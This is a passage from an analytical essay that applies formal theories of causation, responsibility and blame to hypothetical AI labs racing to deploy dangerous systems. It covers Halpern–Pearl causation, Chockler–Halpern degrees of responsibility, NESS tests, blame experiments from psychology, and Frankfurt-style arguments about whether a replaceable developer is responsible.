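To keep the answer, we need a different standard of what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock list several, including what happens most often, what morality requires, what institutions' policies permit and how a device is supposed to work. Lab A would choose frequency and argue that some lab nearly always deploys in a race. A moral standard treats the two cases differently, because the situation we imagine for the bodyguard, where someone drinks poison without an antidote, is worse than what happened, while the one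 we imagine for Lab A, where nobody deploys a dangerous system, is better. Lab A can hardly reject the moral standard outright if, like most people who use this defence, it admits that no deployment would have been better.

Even so, a finding that Lab A was a cause would then rest partly on a moral judgement. Halpern and Hitchcock recognise a related danger, that a modeller could defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual situation as more normal than every alternative that would support the claim. They think psychology and law supply enough standards to criticise such a ranking, though not always enough to identify the right one.

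One could also drop the ranking and accept that the antidote was a cause in the second coffee case, since it neutralised poison that was in the cup. This may seem strange because the bodyguard deserves no thanks, but that is a separate question from whether the antidote worked. This answer is not available for the first case, where the antidote had nothing to neutralise. Hitchcock (2009) replied to Hall in another paper called *Structural Equations and Causation*, with counterexamples to the theory Hall had proposed instead, so distinguishing defaults from departures is evidently not a simple solution.

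### Unequal contributions

The definition also has trouble when two parties contribute unequal amounts to the same harm. In an example from Dyrkolbotn (2017), *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Bob dies if he receives at least one full dose of a poison. Jane gives him half a dose and Julie gives him a full one. Under the original and updated versions, Jane is a cause of his death, because it would have depended on her half-dose if Julie had given only half. Under the modified version, Julie's dose is a cause by itself, since Bob would have lived without it. The two doses together therefore fail AC3, and Jane's is not even part of a cause.

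This result depends on what Julie could have done instead. If her only alternative was to give half a dose, changing her act alone would not have saved Bob, since her half and Jane's would together have been lethal. Saving him would also have required Jane to give nothing, so Jane becomes part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn asks why Jane's causal status should depend on options that Julie never took. He also replaces Julie with two people who each give 99% of a dose. Jane again becomes part of a cause, although her share of the poison is now smaller.

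The same thing would happen with the power grid that fails at fifteen million requests a minute, when Lab A's agents send fifteen million and Lab B's send eleven million. Under the modified version, Lab A is a cause and Lab B is not, provided that Lab A could have sent nothing. The earlier versions make Lab B a cause if Lab A could have sent, say, ten million, but not if its agents could only run at full strength or not at all. (Wright's NESS test avoids this by counting a part of Lab A's traffic.)

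Halpern discusses a similar case, in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 would have been enough to kill the fish. He says it isn't clear whether the smaller polluter is a cause. The law would typically treat it as a contributing cause, and he suggests using a separate measure of blame that allows for a polluter's uncertainty about how much the other will dump. The smaller polluter then gets some blame without being a cause, which seems odd because its waste was also in the water that killed the fish.

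More detailed variables would help here too. Suppose the model has one variable for whether Lab A's traffic brought down the grid alone and another for whether the two labs' traffic did so together. The traffic was in fact mixed, so the first variable is 0. If we hold it at 0 and remove Lab B's requests, the grid does not fail in the model, so Lab B is a cause even under the modified version. But a lab that sent a single request would then be a cause too.

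Dyrkolbotn accepts that very small contributions are causes, because he doubts that anyone could say how much poison is enough to count. He proposes that "preemption requires proof". If an act looks like a cause, we should treat it as one unless the model contains another variable, not itself a cause, whose actual value shows that something blocked the act. In late preemption HB is such a variable, and its value of 0 shows that Lab B's system did no damage. No such variable shows that Julie's poison blocked Jane's. Under this rule, a lab that deployed a dangerous system could avoid being counted as a cause by proving that its system never took effect, but not by showing that a rival's system did more damage.

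## How much responsibility does a replaceable developer bear on Chockler and Halpern's measure?

Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, an act either is a cause of an outcome or is not. A lab that brought about a catastrophe alone is a cause, and so is each of twenty labs that all deployed at once. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern add a number from 0 to 1, which is higher the closer an act came to making the difference. In the standby case, Lab A's number is 1, the maximum, unless one imagined situation is ruled out, even though Lab A's defence is that it made no difference.

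Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If Mr B wins 6–5, any of the six people who voted for him could have changed the result alone. If he wins 11–0, nobody could have. Each vote is still a cause of the 11–0 victory, because the result would have depended on it if five of the others had voted for his opponent. Chockler and Halpern define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

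1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change before the outcome depends on the act. If the act is not a cause, its degree is 0. In the 6–5 election nothing else has to change, so k is 0 and each of the six voters has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 election k is 5, and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

A degree of 1/6 means that five other votes would have had to change before the voter's own vote decided the election. The degrees are not shares of a whole, because they need not add up to 1. Those of the eleven voters with 1/6 each add up to 11/6, and those of the six voters in the close election add up to 6.

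When we count changes, holding a variable at its actual value costs nothing, even if its equation would have given it another value. This rule settles the standby case. (The measure uses the original version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. The modified version holds variables only at their actual values, so k would always be 0 and the formula would need changing.)

### The degree for each lab

Chockler and Halpern wrote about voters, marksmen and stones, not AI developers. The results below for the labs come from applying their definition to the three cases.

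In the simultaneous case, suppose n labs deploy and each system alone is enough to cause the catastrophe. If any other lab deploys, the catastrophe happens whatever Lab A does. The catastrophe depends on Lab A only if all n − 1 others hold back, so k is n − 1 and Lab A's degree of responsibility is 1/n. Each lab's degree is 1/2 when there are two labs and 1/5 when there are five.

These degrees add up to 1 only because one deployment is enough. If m deployments are needed and n labs deploy, then n − m of the others must hold back before Lab A's deployment matters, so its degree is 1/(n − m + 1). Two labs whose systems are dangerous only in combination therefore have a degree of 1 each. Twenty-six mills polluted the creek, and we supposed that twenty would have been enough, so each mill has a degree of 1/7 and the total is about 3.7.

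In late preemption, the catastrophe depends on Lab A once we hold fixed that Lab B's system did no damage. Holding this fixed doesn't change any variable from its actual value, so k is 0 and Lab A's degree of responsibility is 1. Lab B was not a cause, so its degree is 0.

In the standby case, we hold fixed that Lab B did not deploy, so k is again 0 and Lab A's degree of responsibility is 1. On this measure, a rival that also deployed halves Lab A's responsibility, but a rival that would have deployed only if Lab A hadn't doesn't reduce it.

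### Which situations may we imagine?

Lab A could argue that its two degrees of 1 depend on unreasonable imagined situations. In one, Lab B's system runs harmlessly with nothing to forestall it. In the other, Lab B stays out even though it is ready.

Chockler and Halpern anticipate this objection. They let the modeller list allowable settings, meaning combinations of values that are reasonable to consider, and test for dependence only under those. In their example, Suzy's stone breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have. If the modeller allows a setting in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy throws but misses, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1. But Billy's aim is perfect in the story, so the modeller may exclude that setting. We must then imagine that Billy doesn't throw, which counts as one change and lowers Suzy's degree to 1/2.

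The same exclusion has the same effect on Lab A in late preemption. If "Lab B deploys but its system does not take effect" is not allowable, the catastrophe depends on Lab A only when Lab B does not deploy. That requires one change, so k is 1 and Lab A's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

The exclusion has a larger effect in the standby case, where it reduces Lab A's degree of responsibility to 0. The catastrophe is avoided only if neither lab deploys. If that situation is not allowable, Lab A's holding back prevents the catastrophe in none of the remaining situations, so Lab A is not a cause.

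| | What we imagine about Lab B | k | Lab A's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous case, two labs | It holds back | 1 | 1/2 |
| Late preemption | It deploys, but its system does no damage | 0 | 1 |
| Late preemption, with that setting excluded | It holds back | 1 | 1/2 |
| Standby case | It stays out, as it did | 0 | 1 |
| Standby case, with "neither deploys" excluded | Nothing is left to imagine | – | 0 |

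So the "someone else" argument returns as a claim about which scenarios we may consider. Lab A now argues that a world in which both labs hold back is too far-fetched to count, rather than that its deployment made no difference. If we accept this, its responsibility drops from the maximum to zero.

There is good reason to exclude the possibility that Billy misses, because once a well-aimed stone is in the air, nothing more has to be decided. That reason doesn't apply to Lab B, because a company that is ready to deploy still has to decide to do so, and its board, a regulator or a bad test result could stop it. Lab A also treats its own decision as open and Lab B's as fixed, but Lab B could have said the same about Lab A if it had deployed first. Executives and employees of AI companies have called for the whole industry to slow down, and a lab that joined such a call can hardly claim that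 joint restraint is unthinkable.

Lab A might answer that it is excluding only the narrower case in which Lab B was ready to step in and yet did not. If we accept this and add a variable for whether Lab B is ready, we can imagine that Lab B was never ready, perhaps because its training run had failed. Lab B's staying out then needs no further explanation, and the catastrophe depends on Lab A. That takes one change, so Lab A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. With r ready rivals, all of them would have to be unready, so Lab A's degree would be 1/(r + 1). Lab A's degree falls to 0 only if it excludes every situation in which neither lab deploys, whatever the reason.

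In his later review, Halpern replaces the list of allowable settings with the ranking by normality, which leaves the same choice to the modeller.

### Degree of blame

When we calculate a degree of responsibility, we assume that we know all the facts. To judge a decision, we also need to consider what the agent believed when it acted, so Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame. To calculate it, we work out the agent's degree of responsibility in each situation it considered possible before acting, multiply each degree by the probability the agent gave to that situation, and add up the results.

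Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thought he had a one in ten chance of holding the loaded rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

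Suppose that Lab A knows its system will cause a catastrophe but isn't sure about its rival. It thinks there is a 20% chance that no rival is ready, a 30% chance that Lab B will deploy simultaneously and a 50% chance that Lab B is on standby. Its degrees of responsibility in these situations are 1, 1/2 and 1, so its degree of blame is

(0.2 × 1) + (0.3 × 1/2) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.85

If "neither lab deploys" is not allowable when Lab B is on standby, the last term is 0 and the blame falls to 0.35. If we may imagine only that Lab B was not ready, the last term is 0.25 and the blame is 0.6. (The exclusion can't sensibly extend to the first situation. When no rival is ready and Lab A holds back, neither lab deploys as a matter of course.)

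Most labs would not be certain of a catastrophe. If Lab A thought there was a 10% chance that both labs' systems shared a fatal flaw, and that the systems were otherwise harmless, each term would be a tenth as large and Lab A's blame, which is its expected responsibility before the event, would be 0.085. Once the catastrophe has shown that the flaw was real, the figure returns to 0.85. Halpern suggests using the earlier beliefs when deciding what to do and the later ones when judging what has happened. If investigators then find out what Lab B was doing, no uncertainty remains and Lab A's blame equals its degree of responsibility.

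Chockler and Halpern use an example from the statistician Glenn Shafer to show how much the degree of blame depends on when it is assessed. A farmer sprays insecticide, which raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs $300, so before anyone is ill the spraying costs the neighbour $30 on average. If the neighbour then catches a cold, there is a one in three chance that he would have escaped it without the spraying, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

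### What Lab A should have known

Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame can be applied to the beliefs an agent had or to those he should have had, and it doesn't determine which to use. They describe a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor didn't know about the danger. Relative to his actual beliefs his blame is 0, so if only those beliefs counted, ignorance would be a complete defence. But the danger was well documented, and a lawyer could argue that he should have known about it and measured the patient's blood pressure. Relative to the beliefs he would then have had, his blame is high.

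A lab that never tested its system for misalignment is in the doctor's position. It may sincerely have assigned no probability to deployment leading to catastrophe. If a standard test would have revealed the flaw, we can calculate the lab's blame from what it would have believed after running the test.

The same question arises about Lab A's beliefs about its rivals, which a lab in a race is most likely to get wrong. Suppose Lab A was convinced that four other labs would deploy equally dangerous systems on the same day, when in fact there were no other labs. Its degree of responsibility is 1, but its degree of blame relative to that belief is 1/5. A lab can therefore lower its blame by exaggerating the competition, if we accept its actual beliefs. We should instead ask what it would have believed if it had looked carefully at its rivals. It can also be hard to establish what a company did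 believe. Halpern notes that corporations often try to hide what they knew, for example by deleting emails.

### Why extra rivals lower the number

Under the but-for test, one other reckless lab is enough to clear Lab A completely. Chockler and Halpern's measure also lowers Lab A's responsibility when other labs deploy, but gradually. If a hundred labs deploy at once, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/100, even though each released a system that was enough to cause the catastrophe by itself and behaved no better than if it had deployed alone.

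Chockler and Halpern also apply the measure to computer programs, to find out how well a program would withstand faults. If a program has to reach a certain state at least once and reaches it three times, each occasion has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and the program would still meet its requirement if two of them failed. A low degree is a good sign here because it means the program has backups. In a race, the labs are one another's backups in producing a catastrophe. Lab A's degree of 1/100 therefore measures how hard it would have been to prevent the catastrophe by persuading labs one at a time, not how badly Lab A behaved.

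The dilution also depends on what the causal model includes. Suppose that ninety-nine companies deploy copies of a published system, while Lab A deploys a system of its own. If the model has variables only for the deployments, Lab A's degree of responsibility is 1/100. If it also has a variable for the publication, a single change to that variable removes all ninety-nine rivals, and Lab A's degree rises to 1/2. If Lab A was also the publisher, its act of publishing has a degree of 1/2 as well, because the catastrophe would have depended on the publication if Lab A had not deployed its own system. Having many rivals is therefore a weak excuse when they all rely on one source.

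Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". They deliberately left intentions and alternative courses of action out of their definitions, although both seem necessary for moral questions. They write that Truman was certainly responsible in part, and to blame, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that deciding whether dropping the bombs was morally reprehensible also requires considering what else he could have done and what would have followed. So a degree of 1/2 doesn't mean that Lab A deserves half the condemnation it would have deserved alone. Whether the difference an agent makes should affect its blameworthiness is a separate question.

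### Other ways of counting

Halpern admits that the formula is naive and considers several replacements. One is 1/2ᵏ, which falls faster as k grows. With five labs deploying simultaneously, each lab's degree of responsibility would drop from 1/5 to 1/16, so the objection that the measure dilutes responsibility applies even more strongly to this formula.

Another option is to give variables different weights. In the power grid example, the grid fails at fifteen million requests a minute, and Lab A's agents send fifteen million while Lab B's send eleven million. Lab A has a degree of responsibility of 1, because the grid would have survived without its traffic. Lab B's traffic would become critical if Lab A sent, say, ten million requests instead. That is one change, so Lab B's degree is 1/2. But a lab that sent a single request would also have a degree of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern suggest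 dividing the act's weight by the total weight of the act and the variables that must change. If we weight the labs by their traffic, Lab B's degree is 11/(11 + 15), or about 0.42, and the single-request lab's degree is almost 0.

Weights make no difference when every contribution was needed. Chockler and Halpern describe a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on it and another dumps 100. They write that each person has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and that weights would let us assign more to the first. But the porch would have stood if either load had been missing, so their definition gives both people a degree of 1 and leaves no changes to weight. Halpern later doubts that weights capture all our intuitions, since many people would think it right to give unequal contributors the same degree when both were needed.

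His third suggestion is to count how many changes would make an act critical, so the modeller doesn't have to choose weights. If Lab A could have sent any whole number of millions from zero to fourteen instead of fifteen, Lab B's traffic would have been critical for the eleven alternatives from four million to fourteen million, giving Lab B a degree of responsibility of 11/15. A lab that sent one million would have a degree of 1/15, so the degree rises with the size of the contribution. Halpern had not explored the consequences of this version.

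Researchers who work on robots and self-driving cars have proposed different measures. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) measures how far one agent's movement reduces another's options. For example, it compares the collision-free movements open to a pedestrian with those she would have had if a robot had moved as people normally expect. A robot that rules out half of her options scores 0.5. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the robot left her more options than expected.

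This measure has the same problem as the but-for test. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot and a pedestrian block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. If either had stayed where it was, the other would still have blocked both moves, so each scores 0. The paper therefore calculates a score for the pair, which is positive, and adds a procedure that sorts the members of groups into tiers. Agents that restrict someone alone or, as here, jointly come in the first tier, and agents whose influence appears only once we take that tier into account come lower.

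Two labs that deploy simultaneously would likewise score 0 separately and more than 0 together. In the standby case, Lab A would get a positive score by itself, because the calculation changes one agent's move and holds the others' moves fixed. But Lab A could dispute the baseline. An agent that does what people expect of it scores 0 by definition, so if everyone expects labs in a race to deploy, Lab A scores 0 whatever its system does. This is another form of the dispute about allowable settings, and the answer again depends on whether "expected" means usual or proper.

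Other measures do divide responsibility into shares. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, start from a form of the NESS test and use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the members of a group according to what each adds, averaged over every order in which the group could have assembled. In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Had both braked, the first would still have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance, so there was a 12% chance that both would have failed to stop and crashed. The measure divides the remaining 0.88, giving 0.64 to the first car and 0.24 to the second, because braking was more likely to stop the first.

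By this method, each voter in the 11–0 election gets 1/11, and two simultaneous labs get 1/2 each. The labs in the standby case also get 1/2 each, although Lab B released nothing. This is because Mu and Najib assess agents' strategies, which include what an agent would do in situations that never arise. Lab B's strategy was to deploy if Lab A held back, which guarantees a catastrophe whatever Lab A does. Lab A's strategy of deploying also guarantees one. Lab B's share is odd for a measure of who caused the catastrophe, although some people may think Lab B deserves it for what it was prepared to do.

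### How people divide responsibility

These formulas don't have to match ordinary judgement, but if people judged completely differently, it would be hard to see why the number should be called responsibility. Psychologists have tested Chockler and Halpern's measure several times.

In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) had 69 people play a game in which they had twelve seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. Each person was on a team with three computer players. After each of ten rounds, participants rated every player's responsibility for the team's win or loss from 0 to 10. Three groups of participants played under different rules. In the first group, a team lost if its members' errors added up to more than six. In the second, it lost if the worst player was off by more than two. In the third, it won only if the best player was exactly right.

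The second rule produces a case very like the simultaneous one. If two players are each out by more than two, either error alone is enough to lose the round. By the but-for test neither player is responsible, whereas on Chockler and Halpern's measure each should get 5 out of 10. The experimenters compared people's ratings with both predictions and with a third, that people simply rate players by the size of their errors. The median correlation with the ratings was 0.61 for Chockler and Halpern's measure, 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for the size of the errors. Chockler and Halpern's measure was the best fit for 52 of the 69 participants, the size of the errors for 17, and the but-for test for none. Still, people paid some attention to the size of an error even when the rules made it irrelevant.

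Because the players all had the same role, the results could also mean that people just divide responsibility among everyone who failed, without considering how the failures combined. To rule this out, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, gave team members different roles. In their first experiment, 83 students read about four chefs on a television show. Two made starters, one made the main course and one made dessert. The team needed at least one good starter, a good main course and a good dessert. When all four chefs failed, the students blamed the first starter chef 5.55 on a seven-point scale. When the other starter chef succeeded, so that the first chef's starter was no longer needed, his blame fell to 4.46. When the main course succeeded instead, his blame barely changed, at 5.43. Three chefs failed in both cases, so the students were not simply dividing blame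 by the number of people who failed.

A second experiment, with 61 students, used the same team structure but a different task and a scale from 0 to 10. In one case, the players in roles equivalent to the main course and dessert succeeded but the two starters failed, so the first starter's success would have saved the team. His blame was 6.95, compared with 5.75 when everyone failed. Chockler and Halpern's measure also predicts a drop when everyone failed, but a much larger one, from 1 to 1/3, whereas the lower rating was over four-fifths of the higher one. Ratings on such a scale needn't be proportional to anything, but people seem to reduce a person's blame when others also fail by far less than the formula does.

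In both experiments people also blamed the main course and dessert chefs more than the starter chefs when everyone failed, although two changes would have made any of the four critical. Zultan and colleagues noticed that a starter chef could become critical in only one way, if the main course and dessert both succeeded. There were two ways for the dessert chef, because the main course could succeed with either starter. They proposed combining these routes by replacing k with 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …), where n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of changes the routes require. For the dessert chef, two routes of two changes give a value of 1, so the degree of responsibility is 1/2, while a starter chef's remains 1/3.

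They tested this on 40 more people in a new arrangement where the team won if player D succeeded together with either player C or both A and B. When everyone failed, the new formula gives D a degree of responsibility of 0.6, C 1/2, and A and B 1/3 each. The average ratings, out of 20, followed the predicted order, with 19.25 for D, 15.35 for C and about 13 each for A and B. People also blamed C less when B succeeded, which the formula did not predict. With n simultaneous labs, the new formula would not change Lab A's degree of responsibility, because Lab A can become critical in only one way, which is for all the others to hold back.

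In these experiments the other players had really failed. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, studied people who could have stepped in but didn't have to, which is closer to the standby case. Participants read about a village where building a ship took one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. The ship was always built, and the three who built it had between zero and three possible replacements each. Participants then rated how responsible each of them was from 0 to 100. If each replacement i would have been available with probability pᵢ, the chance of finding one is

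1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Participants gave lower ratings when this chance was higher. The first replacement made the most difference, and each further one made less. Among the 50 participants who judged craftspeople, the formula best explained the ratings of 32. The other 18 came closer to rating everyone equally for an equal contribution, and one participant commented that the ship needed all three trades however many people were available. Another 50 participants judged gears in a machine and gave similar answers. In *Corrigendum to 'If not me, then who?'*, Wu and Gerstenberg corrected their statement that they had assigned people to the two versions at random. This weakens the comparison between craftspeople and gears but not the finding about replacements, because each participant saw cases with different numbers of replacements.

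So most people do consider a replaceable person less responsible, even when the replacement never acts. This gives some support to Lab A and counts against the plain version of Chockler and Halpern's measure, on which a standby rival makes no difference. It fits better with the version in which we imagine that the rivals were not ready. Wu and Gerstenberg themselves read the measure this second way, counting one change for every replacement who would have had to be unavailable. But in a further experiment, people also held a craftsperson more responsible when the only replacement was busy and so less likely to help. Their judgments depended on the probability that the replacement would act, but a count of changes is the same whether a rival had a 10% or a 90% chance of deploying.

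The discount was again modest. The line that best fitted the ratings of the craftspeople gave about 88 to someone irreplaceable and about 60 to someone whom others were certain to replace, which is still far above the 0 that Lab A is asking for. The experiments covered only good outcomes, but Wu and Gerstenberg expect the same pattern for harm. They cite an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in which more people agreed to let a mouse be killed for money when trading in a market than when deciding alone. That experiment mainly shows how people excuse themselves, and others may be less willing to excuse them.

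The person who built the ship had done nothing to make the other craftspeople available as replacements. AI companies affect one another much more, as when one lab's release persuades others that a method works or that they have to hurry. In three experiments, Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu (2026), in *Responsibility for influencing others*, found that people hold members of a group more responsible if they can influence the others, and more responsible still if they know it. If the same is true of judgements about labs, then pointing to close rivals may reduce a leading lab's responsibility less than having replacements reduced the carpenter's, because people will also consider how those rivals got so close.

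## Can a developer be morally responsible for an outcome it could not have prevented?

Lab A can admit that its deployment was a cause of the catastrophe and still deny responsibility by arguing that nobody is responsible for what they could not have prevented. People make similar excuses when they say "I couldn't help it" or "I had no choice". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), such excuses seem to appeal to the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise.

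### Frankfurt's counterexample

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a case in which the principle seems false. In one version, Black wants Jones to kill Smith. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide and can make him decide differently, but will intervene only if Jones is about to decide not to kill Smith. Jones decides to kill Smith for his own reasons and does it, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have stopped him. But Frankfurt thought Jones was just as responsible as he would have been without Black, since Black played no part in what he did.

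Lab B resembles Black in that it was ready to act and never had to. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, points out that Frankfurt's example has the structure of early preemption. The standby case has the same structure. But Black would have made Jones kill Smith, whereas Lab B would not have made Lab A do anything. Lab A could have held back, so the Principle of Alternative Possibilities does not excuse it, even if Frankfurt was wrong and the principle is true. To be excused, Lab A would need a principle about outcomes rather than actions.

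In a 1978 reply to Frankfurt, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen proposed that people are responsible for a state of affairs only if they could have prevented it. In his example, a man is on a runaway horse that he can steer but not stop. He chooses a road to Rome, hoping the horse will hurt some Romans, and it does. Unknown to him, every road he could have taken led to Rome. Van Inwagen concluded that the rider is not responsible for the fact that the horse hurt people in Rome.

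Van Inwagen treated particular events differently, because he thought that an event with different causes would have been a different event. On this view, Lab A could have prevented the catastrophe that its system caused, even though Lab B would then have caused another. Lab A may therefore be responsible for *this* catastrophe but not for the fact that there was one. This defence is more careful than "we made no difference", but it depends on telling events apart by their causes. It also has the strange result that, in the simultaneous case, neither lab is responsible for the fact that there was a catastrophe, since neither could have prevented there being one, although both deployed and nobody else was involved.

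In his more recent *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen (2025) defends a weaker requirement, that if something is a person's fault, there is something the person should have done and didn't. He argues that it can't be true that people should have done what they were unable to do, so they must at some point have been able to act differently. In his example, Henry promises to feed a cat but goes to Camp David instead, and the cat starves. If a neurosurgeon would have changed Henry's mind had he decided to stay, van Inwagen says that Henry was unable to stay, so it is not true that he should have stayed.

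Lab A is more like a Henry who could have stayed at home and put the cat's food out, but whose neighbour would then have stolen it. Because Henry was able to put the food out, he meets van Inwagen's 2025 requirement, and so does Lab A. This doesn't prove that either is at fault, but neither can use this argument as an excuse.

Van Inwagen also describes an ambulance driver who has taken methamphetamine and is too impaired to remember the right address. He goes to the wrong one, and the patient dies. He is responsible because he chose to take the drug. A lab can likewise lose its power to prevent a catastrophe through its own earlier choices. If Lab B was ready in March only because it had trained on models that Lab A released the year before, Lab A cannot escape responsibility just by showing that it was powerless in March.

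### Avoiding being the cause

Lab A could not have prevented the catastrophe, but it could have avoided causing it. Theories of responsibility differ on whether that matters. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) observe in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* that some researchers hold agents responsible for what they caused, and others for what they had a strategy to prevent.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 2012, take the first approach. They hold a person responsible for an outcome if three conditions are met:

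1. The person chose autonomously.
2. The choice was a cause of the outcome under the NESS test.
3. The person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

The third condition, the unusual one, holds if the person had another reasonable option with a higher "avoidance potential" than the one they chose. Braham and van Hees define an option's avoidance potential as the number of situations in which taking it would not have made the person a cause of the outcome. They count only situations that could realistically arise, given what the other people involved want.

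Suppose two snipers fire at the same moment and both bullets are fatal. The second sniper was determined to shoot whatever the first did, so the only realistic situation is one in which the second sniper fires. The first sniper is then a cause of the death if he shoots and not if he holds fire, so shooting has an avoidance potential of 0 and holding fire has an avoidance potential of 1. He is responsible for the death, although the victim would have died anyway. By the same reasoning, both labs are responsible in the simultaneous case.

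The other option also has to be one we could reasonably ask the person to take. In Braham and van Hees's example, a driver hands over his car at gunpoint to a man who then uses it in a bank robbery, and people are hurt. The driver could have refused, but nobody could fairly demand that of him. Lab A might say that holding back would have bankrupted it. Braham and van Hees leave it to a separate moral theory to decide what is reasonable, but it is hard to think of one under which a company may risk everyone's life to stay in business.

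Braham and van Hees acknowledge that their method gives a counterintuitive result in the standby case. One assassin poisons a victim in the morning. A second plans to shoot the victim in the afternoon, but only if the first has not used the poison. Like Mu and Najib, Braham and van Hees assess people's strategies, so the second assassin counts as a cause although he never fires. They suggest analysing such cases one move at a time.

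But using the ordinary NESS test for that creates a worse problem. The test also counts Lab A's restraint as a cause if Lab B then deploys, so Lab A would be a cause whatever it did. Neither option would have a higher avoidance potential than the other, so Lab A would not be responsible.

Beckers avoids this by using his Counterfactual NESS test, under which Lab A's restraint would not have been a cause of the catastrophe. Lab A could therefore have avoided causing it, and is responsible if it knew enough.

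### What Lab A has to know

Beckers also disagrees with Braham and van Hees about what a person must believe in order to be responsible. As he restates their view for uncertain situations, people are responsible only if they believed some other act was less likely to *cause* the outcome. He objects that someone could then escape responsibility by making a disaster certain.

In Beckers's example, a bomb explodes if either of two switches is on. An assassin controls one switch and thinks there is a 60% chance that a colleague will turn on the other. If the assassin turns his own on, the bomb is certain to explode, but because of how its three detonators are wired, he will be a cause only if his colleague's switch is off, which has a 40% chance. If he leaves his own off, there is a 60% chance of an explosion, and he will be a cause of any explosion that happens, because leaving his switch off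 lets one of the detonators work. So he minimises his chance of being a cause by guaranteeing the explosion. He turns his switch on, his colleague does not, and the bomb explodes. Beckers thinks the assassin is clearly responsible.

In Beckers's own definition, an agent who caused an outcome is responsible for it if the agent believed that some other act would have

- made the outcome less likely, or
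- left it equally likely, but made the agent less likely to cause it.

If Lab A was certain that Lab B would otherwise deploy an equally dangerous system, Lab A meets the second condition. It could have kept out of the catastrophe without making one more likely, and it chose not to.

Beckers's definition gives a different result for the worse-rival argument. In the earlier example, Lab A's deployment lowered the risk from 18% to 10%. If Lab A believed those figures and had only two options, it meets neither condition, so it is not responsible even if its system then causes a catastrophe. Braham and van Hees would hold it responsible if holding back was a reasonable option, because it could have avoided being the cause. Beckers's answer seems better here, since a lab that cares more about its own record than about the danger to everyone else has its priorities wrong. But the definition would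 make Lab A responsible if it had a third option, such as deploying a system that it had made safe.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the amount by which the act raised the chance of the outcome, plus α times the amount by which it raised the chance that the agent would cause it. The number α is the weight given to causing an outcome as opposed to making it more likely, and Beckers does not fix its value. If Lab B was certain to step in, Lab A's deployment did not raise the chance of a catastrophe, but it raised Lab A's chance of causing one from 0 to 1 (assuming its system was certain to fail). Lab A's degree of responsibility is therefore α. Anyone who thinks that only the difference an agent makes should count will set α at 0.

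### Blame for the difference made

Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, in effect does this. Whereas Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame is an average of degrees of responsibility, this measure starts from a difference in probabilities. Let δ be the amount by which an act raised the chance of a bad outcome compared with some alternative, as the agent saw it beforehand, or 0 if it did not raise it. The degree of blameworthiness relative to that alternative is

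δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

and the agent's overall degree is the highest figure that any alternative gives. (If the alternative would have cost less, the extra cost is 0.) N is a number larger than the cost of any option. It determines how far cost counts as an excuse, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. The cost term is there because we do not usually blame Bob for Tom's death if Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself.

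Suppose either lab's system was certain to cause a catastrophe if deployed, and Lab A thought there was a 90% chance that Lab B would deploy if Lab A didn't. Lab A's deployment raised the chance of a catastrophe from 90% to 100%, so δ is 0.1. If holding back would have cost Lab A a fifth of N, its blameworthiness is 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. If Lab A was certain that Lab B would deploy, its blameworthiness is 0.

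Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept the same result for Frankfurt's example. If Jones was certain that Black could and would make him kill Smith, his degree of blameworthiness for the death is 0, even though he caused and intended it. They find this reasonable and offer a more realistic case, in which Jones votes for a candidate whom the army will install even if the candidate loses. If the army is certain to succeed, Jones is not to blame for the result, though they add that nobody could really be certain of that.

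Their example is persuasive partly because a single vote rarely decides an election, so we would hardly blame Jones even without the army. The answer is much harder to accept in the poisoning case, which is a fairer test. The answer also makes Jones's blame depend on how much he knows about Black. He is fully to blame if he has never heard of Black, and not at all if he knows all about him. Likewise, a lab that deploys a deadly system without knowing of any rivals gets the maximum blame, while a lab that has studied its rivals closely may get almost none for doing the same thing.

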